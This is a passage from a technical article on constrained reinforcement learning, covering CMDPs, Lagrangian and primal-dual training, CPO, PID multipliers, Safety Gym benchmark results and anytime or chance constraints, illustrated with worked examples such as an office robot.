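| Ordered targets, with one letter to avoid throughout | 0.12 | timeout | 0.91 |
| One goal, with extra duties when certain letters appear | 0.74 | timeout | 1.00 |

An agent can easily explore grids and coloured zones by chance, but a robot arm that must pick up a particular cube and hold it at a given position and angle will almost never do so by accident, so it almost never receives a reward. Cloete and colleagues give the agent rough hints, such as the distance from the gripper to the cube, as potential-based shaping rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged. In simulation, this raised success on the arm's finite tasks from near zero to between 76% and 97%. The designer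 must supply the hints and know in advance what kinds of condition the formulas will contain. The experiments also assume that the labelling function correctly identifies when the arm is holding the cube, which a real robot would have to work out from its sensors.

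## How does a constrained Markov decision process work?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the usual way to specify a safety requirement separately from the reward. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard treatment.

The formula given earlier had one cost and one limit. In general, a CMDP adds three things to an ordinary MDP: a distribution μ over starting states, n cost functions c₁, …, cₙ, and a limit dᵢ for each cost. The agent needs a policy π that

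maximises J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to Cᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to n

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, list constraints for a self-driving car, such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic rules and not damaging the engine. Each can have its own cost function and limit. A policy is feasible if it stays within every limit. A finite MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy, but a CMDP has none if no policy can meet all its limits.

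### A linear program over occupancy measures

The expected return depends on the action probabilities in a complicated way, because a change in one state affects how often the agent visits the others. The problem is much simpler in terms of the occupancy measure from Skalse and Abate's proof. Scaled so that its values add up to 1, this discounted frequency is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

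The expected return equals Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), which is linear in the measure x, and the expected costs have the same form.

Some choices of x are impossible, because an agent can be in a state only if it started there or moved there. This gives one equation for each state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) p(s | s′, a′)

The last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that any non-negative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. The CMDP is therefore equivalent to a linear program:

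maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) dᵢ for each cost, the equation above for each state, and x(s, a) ≥ 0

Efficient algorithms exist for linear programs, but this one requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. Once a program has found the best x, the policy follows from it:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)

This formula also shows why the agent needs no memory of earlier steps. It converts the occupancy measure of any policy, even one that uses the whole history, into a stationary policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. In each state, the new policy chooses actions in the same overall proportions as the old one. Given those proportions, the equations for x have only one solution, so both policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return and costs. The argument assumes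 that the reward and costs are Markov, so the office robot still has to observe whether it has coffee.

However, the best stationary policy may have to choose actions at random. Without limits, the possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner. A limit cuts this solid and can create new corners where the policy mixes actions. With n limits, at least one optimal policy randomises in no more than n states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a version of this result that also covers countably infinite state spaces. With a single limit on breakages, the office robot needs to choose at random in at most one state.

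### A two-state example

Szepesvári illustrates the need for randomness with an agent that starts in a left or a right state. From the left state it can stay or move right, and from the right state it can only stay. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

| First step | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 |
| Move right | 1 | 1 |
| Stay right | 1 | −1 |

The expected cost must be at most 0. Szepesvári states the same condition with the sign reversed, using a second reward whose expected value must be at least 0. Negative costs offset positive ones, so runs that start on the right allow the agent to make some moves with positive cost from the left.

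Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, and let p be the probability that it stays there. Then

- expected reward = 0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.2
- expected cost = 0.8 × (1 − p) − 0.2

The cost is within the limit if p is at least 0.75. The reward falls as p rises, so the best policy stays left with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4. The linear program gives the same answer. Its solution has x = 0.6 for staying left and x = 0.2 for moving right, so the probability of staying left is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

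There are only two deterministic policies. Always moving right earns 1 but has an expected cost of 0.6, which exceeds the limit. Never moving is feasible but earns 0.2, half as much as the best randomised policy.

The best policy also depends on where the agent is likely to start:

| Probability of starting left | Best probability of staying left | Reward | Best reward without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
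| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A wrong assumption about where the agent starts can make a policy unsafe. If the designer assumes that the agent starts on the left 80% of the time but the true figure is 90%, the policy with p = 0.75 has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.125, which exceeds the limit.

### Putting a price on the cost

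Linear programming is impractical for large problems, so researchers often use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on the cost. With one limit, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc, because the limit only adds a constant. If the right λ always gave the right policy, a designer could replace any CMDP with an ordinary MDP whose reward is r − λc.

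In the two-state example, moving right now has a combined reward of 1 − λ, while staying left still has a reward of 0. With the same 80% chance of starting on the left, the results are:

| Price λ | Policy that maximises L | Expected reward | Expected cost | Maximum of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always move | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | always move | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | any policy | 0.2 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
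| 1.5 | never move | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | never move | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

If the penalty is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the limit. If it is above 1, the agent never moves and gives up half the reward it could have had. At 1, moving and not moving are equally good, so the CMDP's solution is optimal for the combined reward, but so is the policy that always breaks the limit. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right penalty solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if the CMDP's solution has to randomise, at least one policy that is optimal for the combined reward does not solve the CMDP.

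The office robot has the same difficulty. If the manager tolerates one breakage in ten runs, the limit on the discounted cost is 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.073. The multiplier for this limit is about 0.25, which is the break-even penalty for this floor plan. At that penalty, the two routes are equally good for the robot. No penalty reliably makes it take the short route in one run out of ten.

### Why zero duality gap does not rescue fixed prices

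*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that can seem to contradict this. Every feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d, so for any λ ≥ 0 its L is at least J(π). The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the return of every feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best feasible return.

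Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit. The gap is zero in the table too, since the lowest value in the last column, 0.4, equals the best feasible reward.

The proof relies on occupancy measures. A weighted average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, and its return and costs are the same weighted average of those of the original two. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limits. This is enough to make the gap zero, although the problem is not convex in the policy, so general theory doesn't guarantee this. Altman had already shown in the 1990s, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, that related linear programs have no gap under suitable conditions. The 2019 paper also covers policies represented by neural networks, for which the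 gap is small if the network can approximate any policy closely.

In the two-state example, the best reward is 0.4 + d for any limit d between −0.2 and 0.6. Tightening the limit by 0.1 therefore lowers the best reward by 0.1, and the ratio of these two changes is the optimal multiplier, 1. A designer can use the multiplier to estimate how much reward the agent would lose under a slightly stricter limit.

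The theorem and the example agree because the theorem is about the best achievable value, 0.4, not the policy the agent ends up with. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same four researchers, proves that every optimal policy for the CMDP maximises L at the optimal price, but other policies may maximise it too. A fixed price is enough if only one policy maximises L.

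Their example resembles that of the security robot that had to divide its patrols between two corridors. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third region between them. If both requirements have a weight of exactly 1 in the combined reward, every policy earns the same, and any other weights favour policies that are not optimal for the CMDP.

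Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she plays, but if she plays predictably, Bob can change his strategy and beat her. Similarly, every policy in the two-state example is equally good when the Lagrange multiplier is 1, but only p = 0.75 gives no reason to change the multiplier. If the agent moved more often, it would break the limit and the multiplier should rise. Training methods can therefore adjust the multiplier as the agent learns.

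The duality gap can return if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which even the best Lagrange multiplier leaves a gap.

### What the designer chooses

A limit has units that people can discuss. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compares limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations per episode with penalty weights from 0.1 to 10. An office manager can decide whether one violation per episode is too many, but would have no way to judge a weight of 0.3. These limits also count every violation equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, a decoration broken on step 20 would count as only 0.12 of a violation, so a discounted limit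 is harder to interpret than it looks.

Trying many weights may not reveal all the available compromises. In the two-state example, a search over any number of weights would normally find only "always move" and "never move" and miss every policy in between.

The effect of a weight can also depend on details of the training algorithm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes tests in which an agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. When the researchers added the lava penalty directly to the reward, even a weight of 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. When they instead applied the weights to the agent's advantages, which measure how much better an action did than average, lava visits fell gradually as the weight increased.

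Ramirez and colleagues found a similar problem outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. A method that adjusted the penalty during training reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed coefficient.

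These results favour limits when the designer has a real limit in mind. But a limit gives the agent no reason to do better than required. If the manager allows breakages in one run out of ten and breaking things saves time, the best policy breaks things in one run out of ten.

### Is randomised behaviour acceptable?

Randomised behaviour can be hard to defend. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Szepesvári says that if a website chooses at random what each customer sees, people will ask who is accountable and how to explain the result. Recording the random numbers would make the decisions reproducible but wouldn't answer those questions.

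A designer can require a deterministic policy, though finding the best one is computationally hard in general. This restriction halves the reward in the two-state example, but *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) found smaller losses in some tests where the agent could only partly observe its state. In one problem, the deterministic policy earned within 1% of the randomised one for at least 80% of the agent's possible initial beliefs about its state. Some policies with a fixed time horizon did substantially worse. The paper also notes that people often prefer a slightly worse deterministic policy in medicine. Montenegro and colleagues train with random variation and then switch it off, and prove that this leads to the best deterministic policy under certain conditions.

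Randomising isn't always necessary. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, discuss a theorem that deterministic stationary policies are enough in certain "atomless" MDPs. Roughly, these are problems with continuous states in which no single state has a positive probability of being reached. A policy can then use small differences between states in place of random choice. A robot could, for example, take the short route only when the last digit of its position reading is 7. This rule is technically deterministic, but it is no easier to justify than a coin toss.

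### Is expected cost the right quantity?

A single run can exceed a limit on expected cost even when the policy satisfies it. Suppose a car has a 50-litre fuel tank, and its route needs 30 litres on half of all trips and 70 on the other half. The average is 50 litres, which satisfies a limit of 50, but the car runs out of fuel on half of its trips.

The two-state example has a related problem. When the agent starts on the left, the best policy has an expected cost of 0.25, which is above the limit. The policy is feasible only because runs that start on the right bring the average cost within the limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies a stricter rule, under which the expected cost must stay within the limit after every possible history. It proves that an optimal deterministic policy then exists. In the example, such a rule would keep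 an agent in the left state from ever moving, which would remove the need for randomness but reduce the average reward from 0.4 to 0.2.

A constraint can also limit the expected value of some function of the total cost, instead of the expected total itself. Kadota and colleagues proposed this in 2006, and *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on their proposal. If the function is 1 when the car needs more than 50 litres and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.01 means that the car may run out of fuel on at most 1% of trips. However, the agent may need to keep track of the fuel it has used, because its location alone may no longer be enough to choose the best action.

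## How are constrained policies trained?

A learning agent usually lacks the transition probabilities that linear programming needs, so most training methods search for the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together by trial and error.

### The primal-dual loop

The standard method alternates between two updates. One improves the policy at the current price λ, and the other corrects the price:

θ ← θ + η ∇[J(θ) − λ C(θ)]

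λ ← max(0, λ + K (C(θ) − d))

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, such as neural network weights, and η and K are step sizes. The Lagrange multiplier rises while the measured cost C is above the limit d and falls while C is below d.

Suppose the office manager again allows one breakage in ten runs, and let q be the probability that the robot takes the short route. For simplicity, count each breakage as 1 without discounting. The return is about 0.35 + 0.18q and the expected number of breakages is q, so the short route is worth taking when the penalty per breakage, λ, is below 0.18. (The earlier figure of 0.25 applied to discounted breakages.) With η = 1 and K = 0.5, each round adds 0.18 − λ to q and then adds 0.5 × (q − 0.1) to λ. Both start at 0, and q can't go below 0.

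| Round | Probability of short route, q | Price afterwards, λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The penalty doesn't pass 0.18 until round 3, when the robot already breaks a decoration in about a third of its runs. Because q is still above the limit, the penalty keeps rising to almost twice the right level. The robot then stops using the short route entirely until the penalty falls again, and the cycle restarts. With these step sizes, q never settles, and its later peaks stay near 0.20, twice the limit. Its average over a full cycle is still exactly 0.1, because the penalty can only return to its old value if the amounts by which q is above and below the limit cancel out.

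The same thing happens with neural networks. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw costs oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. Convergence proofs don't rule this out, because they assume that the Lagrange multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many violations before the multiplier adjusts.

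### Damping the price

The update to λ is what control engineers call integral control. Because λ is a running total of past violations, it reacts late. In the table, λ peaks in round 4, just before q falls below the limit, when a lower value would already be appropriate.

Stooke and colleagues replace this rule with a PID controller, the proportional-integral-derivative controller common in industrial machinery:

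λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

- Δ = C − d is the current violation.
- I is the running total of Δ, which can't go below 0.
- ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round, or 0 if the cost fell.

Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 to the office example, and leaving K_D at 0, changes the sequence of q to 0.18, 0.24, 0.17, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, where it stays. The Lagrange multiplier settles at 0.18. The integral term is still necessary because Δ is 0 when q is at the limit, so only the running total keeps the multiplier above 0.

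In one of their harder tests, Stooke and colleagues had a four-legged robot with 12 joints press buttons while avoiding hazards. The proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, and the robot still earned a good reward. A large K_I on its own also stopped the oscillations, but the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot by reacting to rising costs before they reached the limit.

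The right controller settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the Lagrange multiplier must be ten times larger too, and a controller with the old settings responds too weakly. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training then went almost identically with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

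*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, however, found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a small car drives to a series of goals, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without. But in the worst 1% of episodes, the cost was at least 83 with PID, compared with 64 without.

### Solving for the price at every update

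Instead of adjusting an old price, an algorithm can work out a new one at each update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this by looking for the best small change to the policy that keeps the predicted cost within the limit. From the current policy πₖ, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) chooses the policy π that

maximises E[A(s, a)]

subject to C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

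A is the advantage of an action over the current policy's average, and A_C is the same measure for cost. The expectations use actions from the new policy but states that the current policy visited, because only those states are available. The prediction is therefore reliable only if the two policies are similar. The last condition keeps them similar by limiting D, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. The policies that satisfy this condition form the trust region.

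Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO replaces the cost with a straight-line approximation:

C(πₖ) − d + b · (θ − θₖ) ≤ 0

where b is the gradient of the cost. In the office example the cost really is a straight line in q. If each update can change q by at most 0.05, CPO goes from 0 to 0.05, then to 0.10, and stops.

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the trust-region problem can exceed the limit by only so much:

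C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. The bound is loose for long tasks. With δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 13ε if γ is 0.9, but about 1,400ε if γ is 0.99. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably never exceeds the limit if the first policy is within it, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

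The working algorithm offers a weaker safety guarantee than the theorem because it uses linear approximations and estimates every quantity from a sample of runs. A bad step can leave the policy over the limit with no allowed step that brings it back. CPO then ignores the reward and moves in the direction that reduces the cost. It also shrinks each proposed step until the estimated constraints hold. Achiam and colleagues added a further safety margin by including in the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

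In Achiam and colleagues' own tests, simulated robots had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the primal-dual loop often overshot or undershot it. One four-legged robot trained with the loop stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350. Its cost then rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. For the simplest robot, starting the penalty weight at 1,000 avoided violations but greatly reduced the reward.

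### Keeping the price moving after training

If the designer deploys the latest policy from the oscillating loop, the robot's behavior depends on when training stops. In the office example, the robot breaks a decoration in 35% of runs if training stops at round 3, and never takes the short route if it stops at round 6. The average of all the policies would be right, but storing thousands of neural networks and choosing among them is impractical.

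Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this by making the Lagrange multiplier an input to the policy. During training, the algorithm picks multipliers at random and the agent learns what to do for each one, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After training, the policy's parameters stay fixed, but the multiplier keeps changing with the constraint costs the agent incurs.

Suppose the office robot updates its Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per broken decoration, after every run, with K = 0.1. A run on the short route raises the penalty by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, and a run on the safe route lowers it by 0.01. The robot takes the short route whenever the penalty is below the break-even level of about 0.183. Starting from a penalty of 0, it takes the short route three times, then the safe route nine times, then alternates between one short run and nine safe ones. In the long run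 it breaks one decoration in ten runs, without choosing routes at random. The penalty records how much of its allowance the robot has used.

The method also works when fixed weights fail because several policies are equally good at the optimal weights, as in the earlier task of dividing time between three regions. With changing weights, the agent stays in one region until its shortfall in another makes that other region more rewarding.

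Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most KB²/2, where B bounds the difference between any one-step reward and its required average. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement, that estimates are unbiased, and that the agent has learned an optimal policy for every setting of the Lagrange multipliers, which is hard for a neural network. In a simulated test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it succeeded in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

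An ordinary primal-dual learner could also keep running after deployment, but it would have to relearn its behaviour whenever the Lagrange multiplier changed. In the three-region version of the task, the learner took about 8,000 rounds to switch regions after the multiplier crossed the switching point.

### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared several of these methods on a common set of tasks called Safety Gym. It has three simulated robots: a simple one called Point, the three-wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box at two levels of difficulty, which gives 18 constrained environments. The obstacles include fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins, and their layout changes every episode. By default, the constraint cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe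 contact.

The researchers tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested CPO, which is based on TRPO. Each figure in the table is a fraction of PPO's, averaged over the 18 environments with three training runs each. "Excess cost" is how far the cost was above the limit at the end of training.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost per step during training |
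|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the excess but lost two thirds to three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward because it often failed to enforce the limit. Ray and colleagues called this surprising, and the result is more credible because Achiam, one of those colleagues, was also the lead author of the CPO paper. Approximation error is a plausible cause, since the safety margin had offset nearly all of it in the 2017 tests.

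### Reward and cost on Safety-Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extended the benchmark and tested eight constrained methods. On a button-pressing task with the Point robot, seven of them exceeded the cost limit while earning only 8% to 27% of unconstrained PPO's reward, and the eighth met the limit but earned no reward. On an easier running task, PPO's cost was almost 37 times the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian incurred almost no cost and kept 44% of PPO's reward.

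*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives newer results for 22 tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its agent, UCP, also uses a Lagrange multiplier, but it penalises only the cost above the limit and observes the cost incurred so far. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the average cost. SAC is another standard algorithm, used here with a PID multiplier. A 1 or 2 after a task's name is its difficulty level.

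| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC with PID | UCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, running | 3,024 / 17 | 2,447 / 3 | 3,045 / 15 |
| Point, goals 1 | 16.0 / 21 | 20.2 / 30 | 25.4 / 12 |
| Point, goals 2 | 1.3 / 24 | 0.7 / 37 | 10.2 / 15 |
| Car, goals 1 | 14.8 / 23 | 21.0 / 36 | 33.3 / 11 |
| Car, buttons 1 | 0.1 / 41 | 1.3 / 20 | 6.4 / 15 |

PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was above 25 on 10 of the 22 tasks, though some averages were only slightly over and each task had only five training runs. The results also give PID some support, since replacing the ordinary multiplier with a PID one reduced the number of tasks over the limit from 13 to 11 with SAC, and from 16 to 9 with TD3, another standard algorithm.

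UCP's average cost was below 25 on all 22 tasks. However, the researchers tried four budgets and, for each task, reported the best one that met the limit. Much of UCP's advantage in reward also comes from a stronger underlying learner. On the first Car goal task, a plain Lagrangian version of the same agent earned a reward of 36.7, more than UCP's 33.3, at an average cost of 19. But its cost exceeded 25 in 29% of episodes, compared with 9% for UCP, so UCP's main advantage on this task was more consistent safety.

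The limit of 25 is only a convention, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets it to 0 for the ten existing methods in its comparison. Because UCP can follow different budgets without retraining, its results show how much reward a stricter limit costs. Each cell again gives reward and then cost:

| Task | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, running | 3,027 / 0 | 3,036 / 5 | 3,045 / 15 | 3,054 / 25 |
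| Point, goals 1 | 20.6 / 1.9 | 22.7 / 2.4 | 24.4 / 7 | 25.4 / 12 |
| Point, goals 2 | 1.0 / 2.8 | 3.9 / 4.4 | 7.6 / 8 | 10.2 / 15 |
| Car, buttons 1 | 0.1 / 2.7 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.3 / 7 | 6.4 / 15 |

When the budget drops from 25 to 0, the runner loses less than 1% of its reward. The Point robot loses 19% on the easier goal task and 90% on the crowded one, and the Car loses almost everything on the button task. Even with a budget of 0, the average cost on the last three tasks is not zero. These figures describe one agent, and a better one might lose less reward.

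PPO-Lagrangian did better on *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark with eight environments. There it was the only baseline to meet every cost limit on levels 2 and 3, while unconstrained PPO met the limit in at most a quarter of the environments at any level. PPO-Lagrangian's results differed between the two benchmarks, which is a reason not to rely on either to predict its performance on a new task.

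### Learning from logged data

All these methods adjust the penalty weight by running the policy and measuring its cost. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded runs, perhaps because experimenting with a real vehicle would be too dangerous. It still has to keep expected cost within a limit, but it can't run its new policy to check whether it does.

One option is to imitate only the safest recorded runs, but discarding the others leaves less data and can make the policy overcautious. Other methods use the records to estimate future reward and cost, then use a Lagrange multiplier to weigh one against the other. These estimates are least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the records.

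A more recent approach trains a sequence model, similar to those used for text, to predict the next action from the previous steps and the reward and cost still to come. After training, the user asks for a high reward and a low cost. One model can therefore be used with several cost limits, but it isn't guaranteed to achieve the requested reward and cost. For example, if the office records contain only short runs that break a decoration and long runs that don't, a request for a short, safe run is unlike anything in the training data.

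Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper bound on the gap between the requested and actual results. The bound is proportional to (1/α + 2)H², where H is the episode length and α is a lower bound on how often the recorded behaviour achieved the requested combination of reward and cost. The first factor is 12 if one recorded run in ten achieved that combination, and 1,002 if one in a thousand did.

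Their own method gives more weight to recorded runs that combine high reward with low cost, and adds a penalty whose coefficient rises and falls as in the primal-dual loop. It achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods on a standard offline benchmark. But the coefficient depends on an estimated cost, so an estimate that is too low makes the coefficient too low.

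## What if a violation must never happen?

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish a small, regular cost from a rare disaster. Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 on every run, while policy B has a cost of 100 on one run in 100 and no cost on the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both satisfy a CMDP's limit of 1.

Stricter limits can distinguish between them. In the table, X is the total cost of a run. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) defines all of these limits except conditional value at risk.

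| Limit | Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[X] ≤ 1 | passes | passes |
| Chance constraint, 5% | P(X > 1) ≤ 0.05 | passes | passes |
| Chance constraint, 0.1% | P(X > 1) ≤ 0.001 | passes | fails |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | average of X over the worst 5% of runs ≤ 1 | passes | fails |
| Almost-sure constraint | P(X ≤ 1) = 1 | passes | fails |
| Anytime constraint | P(running total never exceeds 1) = 1 | passes | fails |

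A chance constraint ignores the size of a violation. If policy B's rare cost rose from 100 to 100,000, its results in the two chance rows would stay the same. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does depend on the size:

CVaR = min over ν of ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)] / 0.05

For policy B the minimum is at ν = 0, which gives 1 / 0.05 = 20. This is the average cost over the 1% of runs with cost 100 and another 4% with cost 0.

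The last two rows differ only when costs can be negative. A car with a 50-litre tank might need 60 litres to reach a filling station, where it would add 30. Its net fuel use would be 30 litres, which satisfies an almost-sure limit of 50 on the total, but it would run out of fuel before reaching the station. Other requirements, such as speed limits, apply to each step separately, since driving slowly later doesn't make up for speeding now.

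Agents trained under a limit on average cost can meet it by keeping costs low from some starting positions and neglecting them from others. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Sauté RL* when they used CPO and a Lagrangian method to train agents to balance a simulated double pendulum.

### Keeping track of the budget

To keep every run within a limit, an agent generally needs to know how much of that limit it has already used. Suppose the office manager allows one broken decoration per run. The robot first crosses a crowded room, where it breaks a decoration half the time, and then reaches a short cut that always breaks one. A robot that remembers what happened in the room can take the short cut if nothing broke there, but one that observes only its current square must always avoid it. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves that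 an agent without this memory can do arbitrarily worse than one with it, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the limit d and changes after each step:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

The agent receives its usual reward while z is at least 0 and an infinite penalty once z is negative. Any standard algorithm can then learn a policy that depends on both the state and z. If an optimal policy for this problem has a finite return, it stays within the budget with probability 1.

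The division by γ accounts for discounting, so under a discounted limit the remaining budget z grows while nothing breaks. With d = 1 and γ = 0.9, seven steps without a breakage raise z to about 2.1, which is enough for two breakages in a row. Sootla and colleagues set this discount factor to 1 in their experiments, so the budget never grew.

Software needs a finite penalty, which can again make a sufficiently unlikely violation worth the risk. As the penalty grows, the optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty, but huge penalties made training worse on the double pendulum. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, while penalties of 10,000 and above increased it, probably for numerical reasons.

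On a simpler pendulum task, three standard algorithms with budget tracking stayed within the limit in every test run, but the Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some. On Safety Gym, a few runs with budget tracking still exceeded the limit. Tests can't establish that a policy will stay within the limit with probability 1, because a policy that fails once in a thousand runs on average has a 61% chance of passing 500 test runs in a row.

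Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. McMahan and Zhu show this using the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The agent takes or leaves one item at each step, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. With two constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

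The difficulty comes from the number of possible running totals. If each breakage costs 1 and the manager allows three, the total is always 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the state space grows only fourfold. With arbitrary fractional costs, the number of totals can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute for a 15-step problem. Rounding the costs down reduced the time to two seconds for 100 steps, but allowed the policy to exceed its budget by up to 10%. Planning with a smaller budget removes the excess, but sometimes makes the policy much worse. For example, a car that needs 50 litres to reach its destination can't get there if it plans for 49.

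McMahan later extended this kind of approximation to chance constraints, which had lacked a polynomial-time method for more than a decade. The method handles any fixed number of constraints if the designer lets the policy slightly exceed the limits on cost and probability. Anytime constraints also have an advantage over expected-cost limits because some deterministic policy is always optimal once the agent can see its running total cost.

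### Limits on the cost still to come

A running total covers the cost so far, whereas Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit the expected future cost. After every history the policy can produce, the expected discounted cost from then on must be at most θ(s), the limit the designer sets for the current state s.

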